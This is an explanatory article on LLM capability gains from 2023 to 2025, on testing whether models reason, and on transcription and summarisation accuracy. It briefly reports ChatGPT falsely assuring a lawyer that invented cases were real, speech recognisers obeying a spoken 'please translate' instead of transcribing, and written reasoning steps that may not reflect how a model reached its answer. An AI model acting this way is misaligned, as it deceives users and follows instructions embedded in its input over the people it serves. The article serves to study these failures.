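# Rapid gains in large language models from 2023 to 2025, and whether the models reason

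## What language models do and what counts as reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It generates text by predicting one token after another. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. In 2023 their output was fluent but often wrong. By the end of 2025 people were using them to transcribe recordings, summarise documents and carry out long tasks with software tools. Few people dispute that task performance, meaning how often the final output is correct or accepted, rose. They disagree about reasoning quality, meaning whether the models reach their answers by valid steps that would also work on a reworded or larger problem, or by some other method that happens to give the right answer.

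### Predicting text and stating falsehoods

Given the text "The capital of France is", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "Paris" and low for nearly everything else. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each prediction depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities: P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × ….

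The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually come next receive more probability. The error measure, called the pretraining loss, is the average of −log P(actual next token). Its exponential is called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor. The two descriptions are equivalent because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so text that a model predicts well can be stored in little space. Pachocki, who is chief scientist at OpenAI, considers most other techniques in modern AI to be only ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Training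 favors whatever improves prediction, and being able to add helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum.

A pretrained model continues text, so when given an exam question, it may well write more questions instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations in which useful answers follow requests, and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This instruction training made it possible for the public to talk to the model.

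Neither stage requires the model to check whether a sentence is true before producing it. The result can be a hallucination, which is output presented as fact that has no basis in the source material or in reality. A well-known example from 2023 is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent judicial decisions that ChatGPT had supplied. When one of the lawyers asked whether a cited case was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm. Legal citations have a rigid form (two parties, a volume, a page, a court, a year), so a model trained on thousands of them can write a new one in which every token is likely, even if the case does not exist.

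### From ChatGPT to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate text) before its answer. The full o1 followed in December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was comparable to o1 and cheaper, in January 2025. OpenAI released o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A year later, *AI #196*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

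This progress is hard to measure because benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) stop being useful once models score near the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model could legitimately get is near 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

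Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They supposed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark of difficulty 1.60 and steepness 1, then, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%; with steepness 3, GPT-5 would score about 96% and the benchmark would be nearly used up. The best models gained around 0.55 units a year. One number cannot hold everything, as Ho and colleagues admit. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images.

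The research group Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of this measure. It finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It also finds that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This was five months before the preview of o1, so the acceleration only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models.

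### Where the gains came from

Developers changed several things at once. They built larger networks and trained them on more text, with better data and methods. They added image and audio input, which widened the range of tasks the models could do. They applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. They let models use more computation on each answer by writing longer chains of thought. They also connected models to tools such as web search and programs that run code.

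Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help separate the first of these from some of the others. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss reflects only the raw pretrained model, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of well-known models with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. The OpenAI values below come from a Chinese news report of the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

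| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models and scores ten points above GPT-4o, so better pretraining did help. But o1 scores more than fifteen points above GPT-4o with the same loss, and o3 scores about six points above o1 with almost no change in loss. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, at nearly constant loss. The table can't show how much of the gain in o1 and o3 came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer computation at answer time, since both models had both.

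OpenAI's longer record fits the same account. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's published values and found that log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. From the same data, thezvi concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, except in GPT-4.5. Both findings call for caution because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make losses before and after the change less comparable. Thezvi's conclusion also does not extend to 2026. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once log-perplexity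 reached about 0.76, though thezvi objects that many things were improving at the same time, so the drop in loss may not have been the cause.

Some of these gains come from better methods rather than more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes roughly a sixth of the training computation it took a year earlier. Kaplan goes further, arguing that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, makes a similar argument to Kaplan's in remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan and McCandlish both still consider computing power essential to AI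 research.

"Algorithmic" is used loosely here, because it usually includes the choice of training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model design by training small models on every combination of yearly recipes and yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two factors multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, far short of sixfold. The experiments were small, covered only pretraining and used fairly easy benchmarks, whereas the scores of Ho and colleagues include reasoning models. The two estimates therefore do not measure quite the same thing, and sixfold is best treated as a rough figure.

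Much of the rise in scores up to 2025 came from training that rewards correct answers. This training strengthens whatever leads to a correct answer, so scores rise whether the model reasons soundly or takes a shortcut. Scores alone therefore cannot show which it is doing, and telling the two apart requires a testable definition of reasoning.

### Reasoning as search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in a question to those in its answer. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on what the search has found so far, so a procedure that always takes the same five steps does not qualify.

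One can find the smallest prime number that divides a given number by trying the primes in order. For 92, the search ends at the first trial because 2 divides it. For 91, the search tries 2, 3 and 5 before ending at 7. Formally, a search starts from an input x and moves through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, each recording what is known so far, until a stopping condition H(x, sₖ) = 1 holds. Here the condition is that the latest prime tried divides the number exactly, so k is 1 for 92 and 4 for 91. In general, one finds k by running the search.

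This definition also explains why written steps have become so important. Each run of the network turns the text so far into one set of probabilities, using a fixed number of layers however hard the question is. Nwadike and colleagues argue, from earlier work in complexity theory, that such a run cannot in general carry out a computation whose depth must grow with the input. Writing steps down avoids this limit because every token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next run, so the text can hold partial results for as long as the search needs. In an idealised setting, a network that can write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps. This theorem shows that some network of the right type could do this, but experiments are needed to tell whether a particular trained model does anything similar.

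A correct answer can also come from two simpler processes. One is memorisation, the near-exact retrieval of text from the model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate it with an MMLU question that asks which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof. The answer, "appeal to ignorance", has to be recalled because nobody could work out the term by reasoning. The other process is association, the use of learned links between words and ideas, which they call comprehension. In one question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and populated areas. The close link between "people" and "populated" is enough to identify the correct option.

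Their example of reasoning is a question about a study in which a special programme for children aged three to five improved their later success at school. The study's conclusion is that a similar programme would help all children, and the reader must choose which of four statements best exposes the flaw. Three of the statements are that children's cognitive abilities keep changing at that age, that a national programme would cost public money, and that many parents hold a mistaken belief about early schooling. None of these gives another explanation of the result. The fourth is that the investigators unknowingly included many children who had already received some other education, which could have produced the improvement by itself. To find the right answer, the reader has to work out what the conclusion depends on and test each statement against it.

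The definition is arguably too broad, since a ten-line program that tries one divisor after another would count as reasoning. It also doesn't cover understanding, and it excludes conclusions that a person grasps at once. Nwadike and colleagues openly accept this last exclusion. They base it on Descartes, who separated intuition from deduction, and on Locke, who thought reasoning begins when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly and has to search for intermediate ideas to connect them. The definition is useful in practice because experimenters can test its claims about behaviour, whereas "understanding" alone gives them no such claims to test.

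### Four tests of reasoning quality

The three labels describe ways of reaching an answer, and the same question can be answered in more than one way. If the question about the children's programme was in a model's training data (researchers call this contamination), the model may recall the answer. Four tests help to distinguish the three ways, and the search for a divisor of 91 is simple enough to illustrate all four.

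Reasoning is valid if each written step follows from what precedes it. Asked for the smallest prime factor of 91, a model might write that 91 divided by 3 is exactly 30, conclude that 3 is not a divisor, and go on to answer 7. The division is wrong, and an exact quotient would mean that 3 is a divisor, but a benchmark that scores only final answers would mark the response correct.

Rewording changes how a problem is presented but keeps the problem the same. In one reworded version, a gardener wants to plant 91 trees in the smallest number of equal rows greater than one. A model that had only memorised the original sentence should fail. But success does not rule out association, which, as Nwadike and colleagues define it, also survives paraphrase and small changes.

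Larger numbers can require a longer search. The smallest prime divisor of 8,633 is 89, and finding it by the same method takes 24 trials instead of four. A model with a general procedure should be able to continue, while one that relies on familiar small cases should fail. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a person who knows the method may also make a mistake in one of the divisions or run out of paper.

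The remaining test is whether the model reached its answer by the intended rule and by the steps it wrote down. If every number in a badly made set of questions were a multiple of 7 and of no smaller prime, a model could answer 7 each time and score full marks without dividing anything. And since 91 is a common example of a number that looks prime but is not, a model might recall the factor 7 and then write out trial divisions that played no part in finding it. Each division would be valid, but the steps would lack faithfulness, meaning that they would not reflect what led the model to its answer. Readers cannot establish faithfulness from the text alone. An experimenter has to intervene, for example by altering a written step to see whether the answer changes, or examine the activity inside the network.

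## Transcribing speech and old handwriting

A correct transcription matches what the speaker said or the writer wrote, so errors are easy to count. Transcription can require reasoning, because recordings are often unclear and old handwriting often ambiguous, and a transcriber who cannot make out a word has to infer it from context. Language models are good at this. The same skill has led them to write sentences that nobody spoke, and it once led a model to interpret an old ledger in a way that looked like the result of arithmetic.

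### How Whisper turns sound into text

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser, in September 2022. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers that describe it, and its decoder writes the text one token at a time. The decoder is a language model with the sound as an extra input, so it computes P(next token | text so far, sound). The sound determines almost every token when the speech is clear, but the earlier text helps when a word is muffled, since "butter" is a likely word after "peanut".

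When nobody is speaking, the audio gives the decoder no evidence about which words to write, but it can keep producing likely text. Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper has no token for silence, so it can avoid inventing words only by ending the transcript immediately, which it does badly.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N,

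where S is the number of substituted words, I the number of inserted words, D the number of missing words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, give the example of a speaker who said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." That makes two substitutions and nine insertions against six spoken words, a rate of 11/6, or 183%.

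Nobody would overlook a rate like that, but people usually calculate it over much longer recordings. If the speaker had said 1,000 words and Whisper had got all the others right, the rate would be 1.1%. A transcript with eleven slips like "take" for "pick" would have the same rate but be much safer to rely on, because readers can often notice a slip but have no reason to doubt a fluent sentence.

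### Sentences that nobody spoke

Koenecke and colleagues tested how often Whisper invents text, using 13,140 clips from recorded interviews, about ten seconds long on average. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke, and the rest formed a control group. The researchers ran the clips through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, while real speech came out much the same, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand.

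Whisper invented text in its transcripts of 187 clips, 1.4% of the total. Of these transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, false claims about people or a made-up website. One speaker was unsure whether a boy in a story would take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he killed a number of people. Other transcripts ended with "Thank you for watching!", which Koenecke and colleagues link to OpenAI's use of online video.

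Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, because 41% of the average clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. The true rates may be higher, since the method misses any invented text that came out the same both times. Whisper improved quickly, and by December 2023 it still invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips. Five rival companies' services invented nothing on these clips, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed.

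Several of the same researchers later made a fairer comparison in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which tested six services on 6,185 clips. All six did worse on speakers with aphasia. The best, Rev AI, had a word error rate of 12% for them and 6% for the control group, and the worst, Microsoft's, had rates of 17% and 9%. Only Whisper invented text, in at least 0.9% of clips, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases involved speakers with aphasia. Its word error rate didn't reflect this problem, since it was the third lowest of the six after adjustment for the speakers and recordings. The ranking also depended on how the researchers cleaned up the text. Whisper did better than Amazon's service when they left most stutters and filler words in, but worse when they took them out.

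The audit appeared in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, before the improvement that Koenecke and colleagues saw in December. Zolkepli's tests of the Whisper models that anyone can download are more recent. On audio without speech, large-v3 wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of background room noise, 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds and 97% of 600 clips of music. It wrote at least a punctuation mark for every clip. The same model gets only 3.5% of words wrong on a standard set of clearly read English. Zolkepli tested the model without the speech detector that developers often put in front of it, so the results for clips without speech do not estimate how often ordinary transcripts contain invented text.

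One remedy is to train the model on silence and noise with an empty transcript as the correct answer. A Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it also recovered only 41% of short phrases that were actually spoken, compared with about 70% for large-v3. It had learned to write less without learning to tell speech from silence. Zolkepli therefore added recordings in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The same phrase was now right for some recordings and wrong for others, so the model had to use the sound to tell which. Inventions on silent clips fell from 62% to 2%, and the share of spoken phrases recovered rose to 83%. However, the model still wrote words for 48% of a larger set of real recordings with no voice in them.

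Invented text is also hard to detect afterwards. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found it in 23.8% of 3,611 hand-labelled Whisper transcripts. This is not a typical rate, because Zolkepli lists such clips among recordings that made a model fail. Detectors that used only the transcript did poorly. One that used the activity inside Whisper's decoder caught roughly two-thirds of the inventions, so the network carries some sign of the problem that is missing from its text.

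Newer recognisers connect an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model, whose learned patterns can also override the audio. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects failures from four such systems. When speech mixed Chinese and English, the systems sometimes translated it all into one language. They also sometimes followed a spoken "please translate" instead of transcribing it, repeated a phrase many times, or left out most of what the speaker said. The test sets consist of failures on real or synthetic speech, so they do not show how often the systems fail or what they do with silence.

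Kuang and colleagues also tried giving the audio more weight. At each step, their method keeps only the tokens that are at least 55% as probable as the top one, then chooses the one that best fits the audio. An automatic detector found that this removed 39% to 57% of the failures, depending on the system. But only 29% of the removed failures became faithful transcripts, and 52% became ordinary recognition errors.

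### Gemini and old handwriting

Context can mislead a reader of old handwriting too. A model trained to predict likely text tends to write "rug" where an eighteenth-century writer put "rugg". Context helps little with names, dates and sums of money, because the rest of a letter rarely shows whether its author was called Darby or Derby.

The historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy have tested successive models on the same 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The documents contain about 10,000 words in dozens of hands, and Humphries and Leddy tried to choose ones that were not in the models' training data. *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* (Humphries, 2025) gives the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025) gives the others. The character error rate counts wrong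 characters, just as the word error rate counts wrong words.

| Model | Character error rate | Word error rate | Word error rate without minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 9.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 4.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 1.33% |

The last column leaves out mistakes that do not change a word's spelling, mainly in capitals and punctuation. For the newer models, it also leaves out text that was too unclear to judge. Eighteen months before Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 1.5 got about one word in five wrong. Humphries compares the new scores with those of experienced typists, who got about 1% of characters wrong in a study from the 1980s, although they were copying typewritten text.

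In 61% of its remaining errors, Gemini 3 Pro replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a standard spelling, as one would expect from a next-token predictor. Humphries found no invented passages in ten runs through the whole set, though a reader of his post reported skipped lines and substituted words. In *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), an editor of American presidents' letters reports a more serious mistake. Gemini read "Vetos" as "Votes" in a sentence about a president rejecting bills, which changed the meaning but left a plausible sentence. The editor also found that Gemini seldom marked words as doubtful. Cohen (2025), in *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, had a better experience with a Jane Austen letter with a second layer of writing across the first. Gemini transcribed the opening and marked the rest as obscured.

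Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest transcription errors when Humphries set its written reasoning to the minimum, and he reports the same of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models. Accurate transcription therefore does not seem to depend on a long chain of thought. Humphries suspects that longer reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct first reading. When he showed Gemini a deliberately confusing picture of a clock, it told the time correctly in 95% of trials with little reasoning and almost never with a lot.

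Independent tests in 2026 show that Humphries's results do not extend to all handwriting. In *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes some medieval pages, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on handwriting but had a character error rate of 28.5%. On the medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts in *ATHAAR* (2026), the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had error rates between 16% and 22%, while the error rate of a model specialised for historical documents was never below 59%. Gemini was more useful for correcting another program's transcriptions of medieval English court records. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's corrections reduced the errors of a specially trained recogniser from 18% of words to 12%, although they made one case worse.

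Humphries, too, still looks for remaining errors. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, he compares Gemini 3 Pro's transcript with those of two other models and flags every word where they differ for a person to check. Koenecke and colleagues compared two runs of Whisper in much the same way.

### The sugar-loaf entry

In October 2025 Humphries asked an unreleased Google model for an exact transcription of a page from a merchant's daybook kept in Albany, New York, in 1758. The model turned out to be an early Gemini 3. One line on the page reads "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1". In place of "145", Gemini wrote "14 lb 5 oz".

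At first this looked like a hallucination, but the arithmetic supports it. Merchants of the time sold sugar in hard cones, or loaves, and charged for it by weight. There were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound. The price, 1/4, is 1 shilling and 4 pence, or 16 pence. The total, 0 19 1, is 19 shillings and 1 penny, which is 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence. Dividing the total by the price gives

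229 / 16 = 14 5/16.

A pound of weight has 16 ounces, so the loaf weighed 14 pounds 5 ounces. If it had weighed 145 pounds, it would have cost 2,320 pence, or £9 13s 4d.

Humphries argues that Gemini must have done something like this calculation, working back from the total to the weight. If so, it searched for a missing quantity and checked it against the other figures, which would count as reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' definition. Gemini is unlikely to have memorised the answer, because Humphries took the photograph himself in the archive and found no trace of the ledger online.

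Association is harder to rule out, because Gemini has almost certainly seen other ledgers, from which it could have learned to expect a weight after a loaf of sugar. One reader also noticed that the gap between the 4 and the 5 looks slightly wider than the gap between the 1 and the 4. A model with better vision might have read "14 5" and supplied the usual units without dividing anything. Humphries has since written the entry as "14 5" himself, though he calls the space ambiguous. He could not repeat the result at the time because Google was showing the test model only occasionally.

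### A test with invented money

Humphries returned to the ledger when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. In *The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025), he reports that the finished model usually wrote "14 5", as the instructions required. When he asked it to interpret the entries and convert the units, it gave the correct weight in all 20 runs. It also filled in a price the clerk had left out. Half a gallon of cordial cost 2s 9d, so a gallon cost 5s 6d.

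GPT-5.1 misread the price of the sugar as 1s 3d and gave the weight as 15¼ pounds. According to its output, it inferred the weight from the price and the total. Its two figures multiply to 228.75 pence, a quarter of a penny short of the real total. If that account is accurate, it worked backwards, as Humphries supposes Gemini did, and got the wrong weight because it had misread the price.

Humphries next replaced the currency with an invented one to make familiar patterns less useful. He removed the unit prices and final totals from the image and told Gemini that the amounts were in snorks, quants and kales, with 15 kales to a quant and 43 quants to a snork. Gemini accepted this in 11 of 20 runs. In the other nine, it responded that the figures only made sense in pounds, shillings and pence.

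One of these objections is easy to check. At £6 15s for 30 gallons, rum cost 54 pence a gallon. Three-quarters of a gallon should therefore cost 40.5 pence, and the ledger has 3s 5d, or 41 pence. With the invented rates, the 30 gallons would cost 4,095 kales and three-quarters of a gallon about 102, but the ledger's figure would come to only 50. The argument is valid, but including it in the reply does not prove that Gemini reached its conclusion that way. Humphries admits that the test was flawed, because his prompt asked for amounts in British pounds without saying what a snork was worth.

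For the last test, Leddy wrote a new page by hand, with six entries in an invented currency of four units. Each entry lacked a price, a quantity or a total. The models had to work out the three conversion rates and the six missing items, for a maximum score of nine. Over 25 runs each, Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. This is better evidence of reasoning than the original entry, since no model could have memorised the page or its rates. But all 25 runs used the same page, so they are weak evidence of how Gemini would do on a different one.

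Much of the difference between the models came from how well they read the image of the page. When Humphries gave GPT-5.1 the page as typed text, it consistently found the conversion rates and five of the six missing items. The sixth was another loaf of sugar. Dividing the total by the unit price gave 10.5, so the loaf weighed 10½ pounds, which Gemini got right every time. GPT-5.1 answered either one loaf or 10.5 loaves, although the entry recorded the sale of only one. It could do the division but did not connect the result with the merchants' practice of selling sugar by the pound.

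## Summarising documents and news

An article can have many good summaries, unlike a recording, which has only one correct transcript. Summarising means picking out the points that matter, stating them in far fewer words and adding no claims that the source does not support. People disagree about which points matter, so counting errors only partly measures a summary's quality.

### Model summaries and freelance writers

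Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested ten language models that predated ChatGPT on articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC. The best was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers then paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. Six judges compared these summaries with Instruct Davinci's without knowing which was which, and overall they preferred the two equally often.

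The judges' agreement with one another, however, was barely above chance. Some consistently favoured the model and others the writers. Instruct Davinci also copied longer stretches of text from the article, averaging 12 words compared with the writers' two. Copying is a safe way to stay accurate, so the tie is better evidence that the model could select and join sentences than that it could restate an article in its own words.

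Instruction training mattered more than model size for summary quality. When Zhang and colleagues gave the original GPT-3 an article about a £140,000 handbag, the model wrongly described the bag as the most expensive in the world, then generated the question "What is the main idea of the article?" An instruction-trained model about 500 times smaller wrote more coherent and relevant summaries.

### Why word overlap stopped being informative

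Researchers had usually scored summaries by counting the words they shared with a reference summary. One such score, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference m and the new summary n, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge". The false summary "The council rejected the new bridge" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83. The accurate summary "Councillors voted to build a crossing" shares none and scores zero.

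The references were often poor too. In XSum, a widely used set of BBC articles, the reference is the article's opening. The standard version of the set leaves this opening out of the text to be summarised, so the reference can contain facts that the text lacks. Crowd workers rated 37% of these references accurate to the source, compared with 97% of Instruct Davinci's summaries. When Zhang and colleagues gave Instruct Davinci five of the references as examples, its accuracy fell to 77%.

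On XSum, ROUGE-L and the crowd workers' accuracy ratings had a rank correlation of −0.27, meaning the two measures put a pair of systems in opposite orders more often than in the same order. The correlation became much more positive when the researchers used the freelance writers' summaries as references. But even a good reference is only one of many acceptable summaries, so a model's summary can differ from it without containing a mistake.

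### Checking a summary claim by claim

A more direct method compares the summary with its source. A person or another language model splits the summary into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, then checks whether the source supports each one. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example that shows both the use of this method and its limits. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. One can split this into three claims:

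| Claim in the summary | Support in the trial's conclusion |
|---|---|
| The drug is for young people with type 2 diabetes | Yes |
| It is effective at controlling their blood sugar | Yes, at two doses, over 26 weeks, against a placebo |
| It is safe | None |

The score is 2/3, unless the checker finds evidence of safety elsewhere in the paper. A stricter checker would also reject the claim about effectiveness as too broad, because it leaves out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. The score would then be 1/3. The method also doesn't penalise omissions. LLaMA 3.3's score doesn't drop for leaving out body mass index, and a summary containing only the first claim would score 100%. Judges therefore have to assess separately whether a summary includes the right information.

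### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee tested how often models broaden a conclusion in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The models were given the texts, so the test measured summarising itself. Two experts classified the conclusions. A third, who did not know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

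A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial found more blood clots with aspirin than with enoxaparin among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis. LLaMA 3.3's summary put this in the present tense, with enoxaparin "is more effective", and left out osteoarthritis.

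The table gives the number of broad conclusions in summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts had broad conclusions themselves. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee did not try the second request with that model.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
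| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, with ChatGPT-4.5 the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That may be too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which drew twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts did, because a test on 100 abstracts can miss a real difference. The comparison between generations is also imperfect, because the researchers used most of the newer models through their websites, where they could not control settings such as temperature. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero, where the model picks the most probable token each time, than at the more usual 0.7.

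People exaggerate findings too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding.

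The test does not prove that the models misunderstand how a study's design limits its conclusions, because it counts forms of wording, some of them harmless. For example, it counts changing "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a finding about coffee and heartbeats as broadening the finding. Scientists often write like this themselves: 88 of the 100 abstracts from general and behavioural science journals had broad conclusions. The models may have learned to do this from such texts. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. For either reason, a model could leave out whom a trial covered even if it had identified them correctly.

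Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies had a more troubling effect, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. A model that recognised its broad wording as inaccurate should have narrowed it. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the request to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they have not tested the idea. Perhaps the models treated only wrong facts as inaccuracies, not missing limits. A better test of whether models understand evidence would ask them which patients, doses and period a conclusion covers, then check whether answering first changes their summaries. A model may be able to find the flaw in the study of the children's programme when an exam question asks for it, but not apply the same skill when asked only for a summary.

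There is little evidence on whether reasoning models summarise better. Peters and Chin-Yee prompted models to work step by step, but this made no significant difference overall. The number of broad conclusions fell from 89 to 76 for LLaMA 3.3 but rose from 46 to 68 for DeepSeek. These results may not apply to models trained to reason.

### Assistants that answer questions about news

To answer a question about the news, an assistant has to search the web, choose pages, combine what they contain and cite them, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. In the BBC's first test of such assistants, journalists judged 362 answers produced by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers and some problem in nine out of ten (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

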